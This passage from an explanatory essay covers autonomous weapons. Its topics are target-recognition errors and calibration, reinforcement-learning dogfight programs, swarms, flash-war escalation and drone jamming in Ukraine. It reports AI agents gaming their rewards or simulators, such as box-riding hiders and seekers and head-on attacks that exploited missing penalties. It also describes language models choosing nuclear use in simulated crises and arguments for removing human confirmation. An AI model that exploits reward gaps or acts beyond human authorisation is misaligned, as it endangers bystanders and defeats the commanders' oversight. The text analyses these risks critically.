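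There are fewer results from real battlefields. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later TNO study by Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, tested one recogniser on vehicles in three videos from Ukraine. The recogniser was right 81 percent of the time in one video, 88 percent in another and 45 percent in the third, which had poor footage. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding objects in drone and satellite images, had the same problem on a larger scale. According to Manson, its software was not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks in February 2022, and the Americans had companies retrain it overnight on new satellite images. She also reports that automatic target recognition on board the Pentagon's experimental autonomous drones has so far been unsuccessful, partly because it was hard to fit the software to many different aircraft.

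Armies train target recognisers on whatever vehicles they have. Breaking Defense's *'That's a tank'* (2025) quotes an American general whose division spent a week training its recogniser on old vehicles used for target practice, which have cold engines and no crew. In ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments*, the general said the system performed well on single targets and later tests were to cover several at once.

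Shaya's network had to pick one of the listed types every time, so its accuracy doesn't show how often a weapon would mistake a harmless object for a target. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier work on cars that conditions unlike those in the training data harm detectors mainly by making them miss things. For a weapon, this is dangerous mainly when the detector misses bystanders.

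A larger model can't be relied on to stay accurate in conditions it wasn't trained for. *SULAND v2* (2026) tested landmine detection from drones and ground robots, and found that the ranking of detectors changed outside the training conditions and that larger versions did not consistently keep more of their accuracy. Software can also raise an alarm when the images stop resembling the training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three such tools on aerial images and found trade-offs between how well they detect a shift and how quickly they respond. Speed matters on a weapon because an alarm may be useless once the dive has begun.

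### Misleading scores

A threshold still offers some protection if scores fall when the recogniser becomes less reliable, but they may not fall. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as *calibrated* when its scores match its actual success, so that about 80 percent of the predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct. The survey notes that calibration often breaks down under distribution shift, which can make the scores too high or too low.

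The gap between a detector's confidence scores and its actual success rate varies from model to model. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) measured the average gap in detectors for self-driving cars. For one model it was 0.44 in clear weather and 0.58 at night, while models of the popular YOLO family kept a small gap throughout. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) tested a drone detector whose gap was only about 0.05, and the standard correction made it slightly worse. Not all recognisers are overconfident, so overconfidence should be measured for each model under each condition.

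People are especially hard to recognise from the air. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) examined infrared drone images in which a person filled 0.09 percent of the picture on average, and the median person was 12 pixels wide and 19 high. At that size, warm pavement and the heat left by vehicles can look very much like a pedestrian. When Zhang and Su pasted the same images of people onto different backgrounds, the detector's scores changed.

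A classifier's high confidence scores are least trustworthy for unfamiliar objects that closely resemble a known category. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) gives the example of an unfamiliar aircraft variant that looks like a C-47, a transport plane. In a test on birds, a classifier wrongly accepted 16 percent of all unfamiliar birds as familiar species, but 44 percent of the unfamiliar birds it scored at 0.9 or above. A stronger image model improved accuracy on familiar species but did not remove these errors.

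Even a perfectly calibrated score can overstate the chance that a match is correct if targets become rarer. Suppose engineers calibrated a recogniser on a collection in which half the vehicles were military. Among vehicles in that collection that score 0.9, nine are military for every one that is not. In the valley, there are 99 other vehicles for each military one. Among vehicles that score 0.9 there, 9 are military for every 99 that are not, so the chance that a match is correct is about 8 percent, even if the images are as clear as before.

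Engineers can correct for this if they know how rare the targets are. Other faults are harder to find because nobody can read the recogniser's rule. The ship's gun had a target profile of three numbers, which any officer could check. The models that van Woerden and colleagues tested contain between 90 million and 1.9 billion multipliers, and none of these stands for "track" or "gun barrel". Engineers often use a heat map that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. In one of the tested models, the highlighted area began to spread from the vehicle to the background when simulated rain covered only 20 percent of the picture. An engineer who sees this has reason to suspect a fault, but she still has to work out what the network used in the background, one picture at a time.

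Alblas and colleagues tried to speed this up with software that groups similar images and describes each group in words. It worked fairly well on pictures of dogs, picking out puppies, dog shows and dogs on furniture. With the Ukrainian vehicles, it mostly grouped images by the video they came from. For the group with the worst results, the description listed silhouette, colour, angle, background and lighting, but didn't mention that the footage was obviously bad.

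### Shape and status

A better camera can help a weapon tell a tank from a tractor. The law of armed conflict also requires an attacker to distinguish people by their legal status. A soldier who is fighting is a lawful target, but she becomes protected once she surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight.

*Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) describes a simulation in which an object's shape did not always show whether it was hostile. Three AI models that can interpret images directed a defence against hostile drones. On average, 70 percent of the approaching objects were hostile drones, 15 percent were birds and 15 percent were civilian drones that could look very similar to the hostile ones. In 240 games, the models attacked at most one bird. Each model attacked civilian drones dozens of times, and in some cases more than a hundred times. The models could rule out birds by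 their wings, but the civilian and hostile drones were both quadcopters.

The visible difference can be even smaller with people. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) points out that most protected people carry no emblem, so an autonomous weapon would have to infer from images that someone is surrendering, wounded or unarmed. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands has the same uniform and body heat as he did a moment before. If he is 12 pixels wide in the image, each arm may be two. A wounded man lying still looks much like a sniper. Better cameras and models should help detect raised hands, which are at least visible in the image.

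A weapon can recognise an object correctly and still be unable to tell whether it is a lawful target. Suppose a bus is a lawful target in the morning, when it carries soldiers to the front, and drives back an hour later with villagers on board. Its shape, heat and speed are the same on both journeys, and a recogniser that gives it a score of 0.97 for "bus" is right both times. A drone that arrives after the villagers have boarded cannot see through the metal roof to tell who is inside. A person might know from a radio message or from watching the village. Software could use that information too, but somebody would have to foresee the need and supply it, and the target profile would no longer describe only what the sensors measure.

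How hard it is to recognise a target depends heavily on where the weapon is used. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, considers a demilitarised zone relatively straightforward because there should be no civilians in it. It argues that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell a fighter from a civilian in cities, where fighters move among residents and use civilian buildings as cover.

### Would frightened soldiers do worse?

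Human beings misidentify targets too, and the best-known defence of autonomous weapons starts from that fact. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that military robots may eventually be able to cause fewer civilian casualties than human fighters do. A soldier who is unsure about an approaching car may shoot because waiting could kill him. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can set a higher threshold and make it hold fire until the identification is much more certain.

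In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, Arkin wrote that the technology should be banned if it can't reduce harm to civilians, but that only further research can settle whether it can. More recent defenders are less cautious. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's history of Maven, quotes a team member who saw American troops hit by friendly fire in 2011. He said an algorithm would never have taken that shot, and added, "The machine can't be worse than a human." The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* makes a more modest case, describing systems that can pause an attack when they detect passing civilians or protected symbols.

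The evidence so far does not support the confident version of Arkin's argument. Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, according to Kraus. In later tests it identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. These findings do not refute Arkin, because people approve the targets that Maven finds, and deaths can rise for many reasons, including more strikes.

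Arkin's argument is weaker for drones, however, because the pilot of a remotely controlled drone can also hold fire at no risk to herself. Much of the advantage Arkin expects from a robot comes from removing the soldier from danger, which remote control already does. An autonomous drone should therefore be compared with that pilot, who may be tired or overloaded but is seldom afraid for her life.

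A proper test would give pilots and software the same sensor data and the same time to act. The scenes would need a realistic share of targets, perhaps 1 percent, because a test in which half the vehicles are military would understate how often a match is false. They would also include unfamiliar terrain, bad weather, decoys, people surrendering and vehicles whose use has changed. Testers would have to set the thresholds beforehand and publish the rates of false matches and missed targets for each condition, so that neither side could look careful by refusing every difficult shot.

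Independent investigators would then have to collect field data on what each strike actually hit. They should count the total number of wrong attacks as well as the rate per strike. For example, pilots who make 100 strikes with a 4 percent error rate hit 4 wrong targets, while an autonomous force that makes 300 strikes with a 2 percent error rate hits 6.

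## How AI learns to outmanoeuvre an opponent

After selecting a target, a weapon still has to reach it, and the target may turn, climb, hide behind a hill or shoot back. Many homing missiles follow a fixed rule of turning until the direction to the target stops changing, which puts the two on a collision course. The rule works well against a lorry that keeps to the road, but an opponent who knows the rule can predict the missile's next move and plan around it. Engineers therefore increasingly let programs find their own manoeuvres by *reinforcement learning*, the trial-and-error method by which the imaginary drone learned to fly where hills blocked its recall order.

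### Observations, actions and rewards

At each step of a simulated fight, the program receives an *observation*, a list of numbers describing the situation, and chooses an *action*, such as a movement of the controls. A simulator then calculates what happens next and returns a *reward*, which is a number. The *policy*, usually a neural network, is the rule that turns observations into actions. Over many thousands of fights, training adjusts the network so that actions that led to a higher total reward become more likely.

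A good move often pays off only later, so the total has to include future rewards. Engineers usually count these for less, multiplying them by a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose a drone can shoot at once, which earns 2 points but exposes it to a return shot that loses it 5 points three steps later. Or it can first get behind its opponent and earn 4 points two steps later.

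| Plan | Total with γ = 0.9 | Total with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot at once | 2 − 0.729 × 5 = −1.6 | 2 − 0.125 × 5 = 1.4 |
| Get behind first | 0.81 × 4 = 3.2 | 0.25 × 4 = 1.0 |

With a discount factor of 0.9 the drone learns to wait, but with 0.5 it learns to shoot and get hit, because the lower factor gives little weight to the return shot. Its designers can therefore make it reckless without intending to, by choosing this number.

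Lockheed Martin's entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials is a well-documented example. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran this contest in 2019 and 2020, and programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters in one-against-one gun fights. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes the Lockheed program, which came second. The program observed both aircraft's position, speed and attitude, as well as its own fuel and the opponent's remaining health. Fifty times a second, it set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. It did not have to fire the gun, because damage was automatic whenever an aircraft was inside a narrow cone ahead of the other's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away (about 150 to 900 metres). At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*) / 2,500, so a second at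 1,000 feet did four times as much damage as a second at 2,500.

A program that starts by moving the controls at random almost never gets an opponent into such a narrow cone, so it gets no reward to learn from. Pope and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards, based partly on fighter pilots' advice, for pointing the nose at the opponent or getting behind it, and penalties for flying too low. They trained three policies, each on a different mix of these rewards and penalties. One manoeuvred for a secure position behind the opponent, another took the most damaging shots at some risk to itself, and the third shot more cautiously. A fourth network chose among them ten times a second.

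### Practice against itself

A duel has a winner and a loser, so engineers can make one side's reward the exact negative of the other's. *A Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for 6-DOF UCAV Air-to-Air Combat* (2022) uses this reward scheme to train a policy from scratch against versions of itself. This method, called *self-play*, supplies an opponent that improves as fast as the program does.

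A program that only fights its latest copy can keep changing without improving. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats her previous self every time but never gets any better. To avoid this, Pope and colleagues kept a pool of opponents. Training began against easy, scripted opponents. Once the program won more than half its fights, they added its earlier versions and imitations of rival teams' programs to the pool, and the opponents hardest for it to beat came up most often. The three basic policies took up to a month to train.

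The result was still not best against every opponent. In sets of 100 fights, the cautious shooter won an average of 28 against the more aggressive versions of the full program and 22 against the more defensive ones. The riskier shooter won 19 against the aggressive versions and 22 against the defensive ones. A real enemy may fly differently from anything in the training pool, which is another form of the distribution shift described in the previous section.

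### Why a policy can fail in the air

Reinforcement learning requires far more practice fights than pilots could fly in real aircraft. Training takes place in simulators because data from real combat aircraft are scarce, costly and often classified, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026). An executive at the German defence company Helsing told reporters that its program Centaur had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's flying experience in a few hours, according to Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets*.

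All those years were simulated, however, and a simulated aircraft never exactly matches the real one. Suppose the real sensors and computer add a tenth-of-a-second delay that the simulator leaves out. Two jets closing at 500 metres per second come 50 metres nearer in that time, so a policy that learned to break away with 40 metres to spare would fly into its opponent.

The AlphaDogfight simulator also gave each program its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, whereas a weapon in flight has only the fused estimate described earlier, with its gaps and wrong matches.

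Long-range combat is harder to simulate faithfully. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) lists the difficulties of fighting beyond visual range: incomplete information, long chains of decisions, few missiles, and the need to manage speed and height as stored energy. *BVR Gym* (Scukins, Klein and colleagues, 2024) states that small changes in equipment performance can drastically change the outcome. Engineers can measure their own missile's range but have to guess the enemy's, and the program learns tactics that depend on that guess.

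The type of computer a program runs on can change the outcome of a fight. When Pope and colleagues moved their program to a different type of graphics processor, the same network gave slightly different outputs for the same inputs, by around one millionth. The program made fifty decisions a second, so the differences compounded, and some fights it would have won became losses. Pope and colleagues dealt with this by cutting the inputs to six decimal places and the outputs to two. Such differences need not lower the average number of wins, but they make a particular fight hard to replay, which matters to anyone investigating why a weapon turned towards a village.

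One common remedy is to train in many slightly different simulators, varying the aircraft's weight, the wind, the delays and the sensor errors, so that the policy doesn't depend on one set of figures. This prepares the policy only for the differences that engineers thought to vary. Another remedy is to correct the simulator with data from real flights, and the clearest evidence that this works comes from drone racing. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues trained a small quadcopter called Swift in a simulator adjusted with measurements from the real drone. Using only its own camera and motion sensors, Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It lost four of the other ten after hitting the opponent and four after hitting a gate.

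In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology won a race in Abu Dhabi against other autonomous drones and then beat three former champions of a human drone-racing league. It flew at up to 96 kilometres per hour with a single camera. Racing shows that a learned policy can fly a cheap drone at its physical limits without a human pilot. But the course is fixed, the gates are easy to recognise, and the drones do not attack each other.

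### From a simulated dogfight to crewed fighters

Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, won the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020. Its program then beat an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the final. Lockheed's program also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. But the F-16 pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and steered with a joystick, while the programs read exact positions from the simulator. DARPA officials described the task as a simple one-on-one gun fight and said use in real combat was a long way off, according to Breaking Defense (2020).

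DARPA moved the experiment into the air in December 2022, using the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. DARPA (2023) reported no major problems on the first flights, although the aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulation. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that pilots sat in the AI-controlled aircraft, ready to take over, but did not have to during the dogfights. The two aircraft practised defensive manoeuvres first, then attacks, and finally met nose to nose, coming within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

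The programs also had to obey training rules that had not applied in the simulated contest. The Washington Times (2024) notes that the AI that won every fight in 2020 had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. The Pentagon did not disclose who won the real dogfights, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the 5–0 advantage remained with real sensors, real flight conditions and a minimum distance between aircraft.

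Most tests since then have involved long-range fights. In May and June 2025, Centaur flew a Swedish Gripen E three times over the Baltic, the third time against a real Gripen D. The testers varied the starting distances and speeds and sometimes cut off command data. A safety pilot was on board. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter*, the program issued commands to fire at the other, human-piloted aircraft. *Breaking Defense* described these commands as cues for the pilot to launch, which leaves the final decision with a person.

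Saab, which builds the Gripen, revealed in autumn 2026 that it had been flying AI pilots for about two years. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reports that they controlled the aircraft in long-range combat scenarios after millions of simulated flight hours. Saab's head of advanced programmes, who represents the seller, said the AI pilots were ready for operational deployment and that the Swedish forces might need months or a few years to integrate them, according to AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026).

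The American tests of 2026 addressed the weakness of the first contest, which was that the AI had perfect information. In April the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to manoeuvre against a T-38 jet and completed 27 intercepts in eight flights. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) explains that earlier tests had relied more on simulated target data. The intercepts showed that the program could reach a good position against another aircraft, but not that it could beat a pilot who was trying to win. They were also too few to give a precise estimate of how often such a program fails, since even 27 successes in 27 attempts would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 10 percent.

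DARPA has also extended the work to ordinary aircraft. In July 2026 it announced that AI was flying a standard F-16 fitted with a control kit. The pilot stays in the cockpit, watches the program and can take back control with a switch (DARPA, 2026). The programme's manager said it was still far from settled how well such an AI would fight in the "fog and friction" of a modern war, and how far people could trust it in those conditions.

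The YFQ-44A is a jet-powered American drone meant to fly beside crewed fighters. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an F-22 pilot gave one high-level instructions in the air. *Test phase* (U.S. Air Force, 2026) records that a YFQ-44A fired an air-to-air missile in a test over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. Neither event means that the drone selected targets by itself. If a person chooses the opponent and an AI flies the aircraft towards it, the AI performs only the "strike" step described in the first section, however well it flies. The line between selecting a target and striking it is less clear when the instruction is to clear an area of enemy aircraft.

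### Tactics nobody asked for

Heron's program won its contest by turning straight towards its opponent at the start of a fight, firing head-on and veering away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet (30 metres) of a collision. The Center for Public Integrity's *Round One* (2020) reports that American pilots in training may not come within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on, so this move would have ended a training flight. Against other programs, Heron's scored 213 kills and lost 16 times. Banger had watched these fights and tried to evade the attacks, but never got a shot off.

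The 500-foot rule prevents accidents and also protects pilots in war, because a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose her own engine. In the contest, the fight ended when one aircraft's health reached zero, so there was no wreckage to fly through. Damage earned the most points at close range. Those rules made a head-on attack a sensible tactic, and the program had no fear of death to deter it.

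Engineers could have foreseen some of this behaviour from the rewards. Two of the Lockheed policies lost no points for being in front of an opponent instead of behind it, and Pope and colleagues observe that they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. An engineer who checks the reward formula for such omissions can predict the kind of tactic, if not the exact manoeuvre. However, it is hard to notice every missing term before training.

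The best-known laboratory example is a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI put two teams of simulated figures into a space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each moment, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers were scored the opposite way. Neither team was rewarded for touching or moving objects. The hiders learned to wall themselves in with boxes, the seekers learned to climb over using ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away first. Reaching this last stage took about 132 million games.

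The seekers then surprised the researchers by climbing onto a box and riding it across the floor to look over the hiders' walls. This worked because the simulator let a figure holding a box push itself along even while standing on top of it. In other versions of the game, hiders pushed ramps out of the world through faults in the simulated walls, and seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at an angle that launched them into the air.

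Box-riding and Heron's head-on attacks came from different kinds of mistake. The box-riders exploited inaccurate simulated physics, so their tactic would not work on a real floor. A drone that had learned something similar would fail in its first test flight, and its engineers would find out. The head-on attack exploits an incomplete reward and might work very well in real air. The harm would appear later, as a damaged engine, a frightened ally or wreckage falling on a town, and a test that counts only victories would record the attack as a success.

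Engineers can add a missing penalty once they know about it. For the real dogfights of 2023, the X-62A team trained and tested programs to comply with rules on collision avoidance, permitted weapon zones and a clear line of fire. But a new penalty also changes the best tactic, and the next program may find a different gap in the rules. In hide-and-seek, the hiders eventually countered the seekers who rode on boxes by locking every box in place before the seekers could move.

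### Surprise and its cost to the commander

Being hard to predict helps a great deal against an enemy. Suppose a drone has to pass a hill on the left or the right, and an enemy gunner can guard only one side. If the drone goes left 70 percent of the time, a gunner who has noticed this can guard the left and meet it 70 percent of the time. If it chooses at random with even odds, he meets it half the time whichever side he guards. The best policy is therefore to choose at random, which means that even the drone's designers can't predict which way it will go.

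The drone's commander may need to know which route it will take, because she has to keep her own helicopters and artillery fire out of its path and may have checked that one side of the hill is free of civilians. She also can't easily tell from a screen whether an odd manoeuvre is a clever feint or a fault. If she aborts every flight that looks strange, she gives up the advantage that the training produced, but if she never aborts one, her supervision does little good.

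People usually learn to trust a pilot or a machine by watching what it does for months, but software can change faster than that. The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI's Hivemind and Anduril's Lattice AIs* (2026) reports that a YFQ-44A switched between AI pilots from two companies during a single flight in February 2026, and Helsing counts the ability to update Centaur between flights among the test's successes. These features are useful, but they also mean that a drone that looks the same may behave differently from one day to the next.

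A commander does not have to predict a drone's every turn, however, if she can rely on firm limits. She may not know which side of the hill the drone will fly, but she can know that it will stay in the valley and below 500 metres. Alongside the April intercepts, the Air Force tested rules meant to keep an AI pilot inside limits set by its operators, according to Ryan. Such limits are a disadvantage in combat, because an enemy who discovers one can use it for protection.

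Frank Kendall, then secretary of the U.S. Air Force, argued against closer human control in December 2023, telling a defence forum, "If a human being is in the loop, you will lose." He said a very good pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act, and an AI a microsecond. This somewhat overstates the AI's advantage, because Lockheed's program acted every 20,000 microseconds and an aircraft needs longer still to turn. Even so, a program at that speed makes 15 decisions in the 0.3 seconds a fast pilot takes to respond. Kendall's argument is strong for a gun fight at close range, but it does not show that a person has no time to choose the target. In a long-range engagement, that choice may happen minutes before anyone fires.

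### Many machines at once

A *swarm* is a group of weapons that coordinate with one another instead of being steered individually. A swarm can divide up targets by auction. Each drone broadcasts its distance from every target, and each target goes to the nearest free drone. If a drone is lost or its path is blocked, the others bid again. No drone needs information about the whole battle, and the crew does not have to give each one a separate order.

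Tests with real aircraft are still modest by comparison. *Shield AI tests autonomous swarm teaming in Oklahoma* (Defence Blog) reports that Shield AI, an American company, tested a team of drones that received new orders in flight, changed their paths and reorganised their formation. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 the company's software flew uncrewed combat aircraft in formation and through long-range combat tactics for the first time. Most published research on using reinforcement learning for long-range air combat still concerns one aircraft against another.

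A swarm's behaviour depends on how its members react to one another, so it cannot be predicted from the behaviour of a single drone. In 1987 the programmer Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock by giving each bird three rules: avoid crowding its neighbours, match their direction and speed, and stay near them. None of the rules describes the flock as a whole, and a bird with no neighbours to react to flies straight on.

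In a weapon, the same effect can multiply mistakes. Suppose that each of 20 drones examines 50 farm vehicles, one after another, using the invented recogniser from the previous section. At a threshold of 0.8, it wrongly matches 0.3 percent of them. Tested alone, a drone makes 0.15 false matches on average, so an engineer might expect 20 drones to make 3. But suppose each drone also lowers its threshold to 0.5 when another reports a match, because enemy vehicles tend to travel together. At that threshold, the recogniser wrongly matches 2 percent of the farm vehicles.

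Among 1,000 vehicles, there is a 95 percent chance of at least one false match even at the higher threshold. On average the first comes after roughly 300 vehicles, and the other drones then use the lower threshold for the remaining 700 or so. The expected total is about 15 false matches, five times the engineer's estimate. Every drone has worked as designed, and no test of a single drone could have revealed the problem, because the rule only takes effect when another drone sends a report.

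Testing the whole swarm helps, but the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of drones. If each drone can be in one of 4 states, such as searching, attacking, returning and out of contact, 2 drones have 16 combinations and 20 drones have about a trillion. Testers can try only a tiny sample of these. The enemy also influences which situations occur in battle, and has reason to look for the ones the testers left out.

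### Could machines escalate faster than people can stop them?

When two opposing forces both use such systems, neither side can test in advance how the systems will interact. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who worked on the Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, warns in *Army of None* (2018) that a small clash could grow before anyone understands what is happening, because the machines react to each other at machine speed and their designers keep the rules secret. He calls this a "flash war", after the stock market's "flash crash".

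On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. A joint report by the two American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC (2010), traces the fall to one very large automatic sale in an already volatile market. Fast trading programs began passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Then the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

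A simple model shows how something similar might happen with weapons. Suppose side A's machines answer each strike with an average of *a* strikes, and side B's with *b*. One strike by B then leads to *a* strikes by A, which lead to *a* × *b* strikes by B. If that product is below 1, the exchange dies out, and if it is above 1, the exchange grows. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.4, the product is 0.8, and an accidental first strike by B leads to about 15 strikes in total before the exchange ends. If B secretly raises its figure to 0.6, the product becomes 1.2, and each round is a fifth larger than the last. A's commander could not have discovered this danger by examining her own software, because only B's has changed.

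Whether people can step in depends on how long each round takes. If each side takes two seconds to respond, ten rounds take 40 seconds. If each response is a drone that flies for five minutes, ten rounds take an hour and 40 minutes, long enough for the two governments to speak by telephone. The strongest reason to doubt that a war could escalate as fast as a stock market flash crash is that weapons have to cross real distances and run out, whereas share orders travel at nearly the speed of light and cost almost nothing. The danger is greatest where forces are already close together, such as ships and drones shadowing each other in a strait, or where the fast response is a cyberattack.

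In other ways, the comparison with the stock market understates the danger. The stock exchange could stop every trader at once, but no authority can do that to two armies at war. Nor can anyone undo a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the crash because the prices had been absurd. A commander can still limit her own side's machines, for example by allowing them only three answering strikes before a person has to approve more. That would end the exchange of strikes in the example after a few rounds, whatever B's figure was. It would also leave her ships less well defended if the attack turned out to be real and large, so each side has a reason to set the limit high.

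There is little direct evidence about any of this. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at the RAND Corporation had experts play out a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems (*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, 2020). In the game, the machines' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended. But this was one game, and its players and designers knew that autonomy was the subject, so it shows that such escalation is conceivable but not how likely it is.

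In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the political scientist Kenneth Payne had three leading language models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and 95 percent of the games included the use of tactical nuclear weapons. The result is worrying for anyone who would ask a chatbot for strategic advice, but it is much weaker evidence about a flash war between autonomous weapons, because the models took turns, had time to reason at length and chose national policy rather than steering weapons. A closer test would connect two independently built control systems in one simulator, hide each side's rules from the other, and count how often a single false alarm grows into a battle, with and without human supervisors.

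## What happens when the radio link is lost: drones in Ukraine

Speed is one reason to automate attacks, but in Ukraine a more pressing reason has been radio jamming. Drones cause about 95 percent of Russia's losses along the front, according to former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov in an interview summarised in NV's *Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*. Pilots steer most of these drones by radio, so both armies put great effort into jamming.

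### Why jamming favours autonomy

A remotely piloted drone depends on one radio link to carry the pilot's commands to it and another to carry video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies and breaks a link when the noise drowns out the signal at the receiver. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the transmitter nearer the receiver has a large advantage.

Suppose a pilot is flying a drone towards a tank 10 kilometres away from her, and a jammer as powerful as her transmitter stands next to the tank. When the drone is halfway there, both signals reach it equally strongly. When it is 500 metres from the tank, it is 9.5 kilometres from the pilot, and the jamming is (9.5 / 0.5)², or 361, times as strong as her signal. Antennas, terrain and the type of signal change the figure, but she will tend to lose contact with the drone just before it strikes. Even without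 a jammer, a low-flying drone can lose contact behind a hill or a row of houses.

Terminal guidance covers this last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports from a test of the Lupynis, a small drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew it towards a car that an employee was driving, selected the car on screen, and let go of the control stick once the software had locked on. The drone, which carried no explosive, flew the rest of the way itself. Dozens of Ukrainian units already use the Lupynis, whose computer takes over for the last 500 metres. The company's test manager said people select the targets, but its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, said the same kind of image recognition can also let a drone choose one.

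Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a Ukrainian study of November 2026, describes how drones and missiles have become more autonomous. Some navigate without satellites by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground, as American Tomahawk cruise missiles did in the 1980s. Others hold a course to an object that an operator has chosen, even if it moves. With a somewhat more powerful computer, a weapon can also find and classify possible targets, so that the operator only has to confirm the attack. According to the study, weapons with existing hardware and software could already attack without this confirmation.

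Whether an army gains by removing the radio link depends on how far from the target the jamming reaches. In an invented example, light jamming leaves the link intact until the last 500 metres in 80 of 100 flights, and all the way to the target in 20. Heavy jamming reduces these figures to 30 and 5. A drone with terminal guidance hits nine out of ten objects that a pilot has selected, while a fully autonomous drone finds and hits an intended target in 60 of 100 flights, with or without jamming.

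| Intended targets hit in 100 flights | Light jamming | Heavy jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted all the way | 20 | 5 |
| Terminal guidance | 72 | 27 |
| Fully autonomous | 60 | 60 |

When jamming is light, terminal guidance helps the army a great deal, but letting the drone choose the target as well would make the results worse. When jamming is heavy, full autonomy more than doubles the number of hits. The table doesn't show what happens on the other flights. A piloted drone that loses its link usually crashes, but an autonomous one may find something else to attack.

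Molfar argues that cheap autonomous weapons would be worth using even with an error rate of 25 percent, because an army can send so many of them. This may be true for an attacker who counts only the targets destroyed, but sending more drones does not protect the people whom the 25 percent that err may hit.

Drones can also overcome jamming without autonomy. Some trail a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer can't affect, although the cable limits their range and can snag. *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (Farrell, 2026) describes a visit to a regiment whose crews fly a heavy attack drone over satellite internet, from a control room that can be anywhere in Ukraine. According to Molfar, an army without satellites or a network of relays can send long-range drones only to places whose coordinates it already has. A drone that finds its own targets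 can also attack moving ones at that range, and Molfar considers this the reason Russia is deliberately moving towards full autonomy. If so, the side with worse communications is under more pressure to adopt autonomy.

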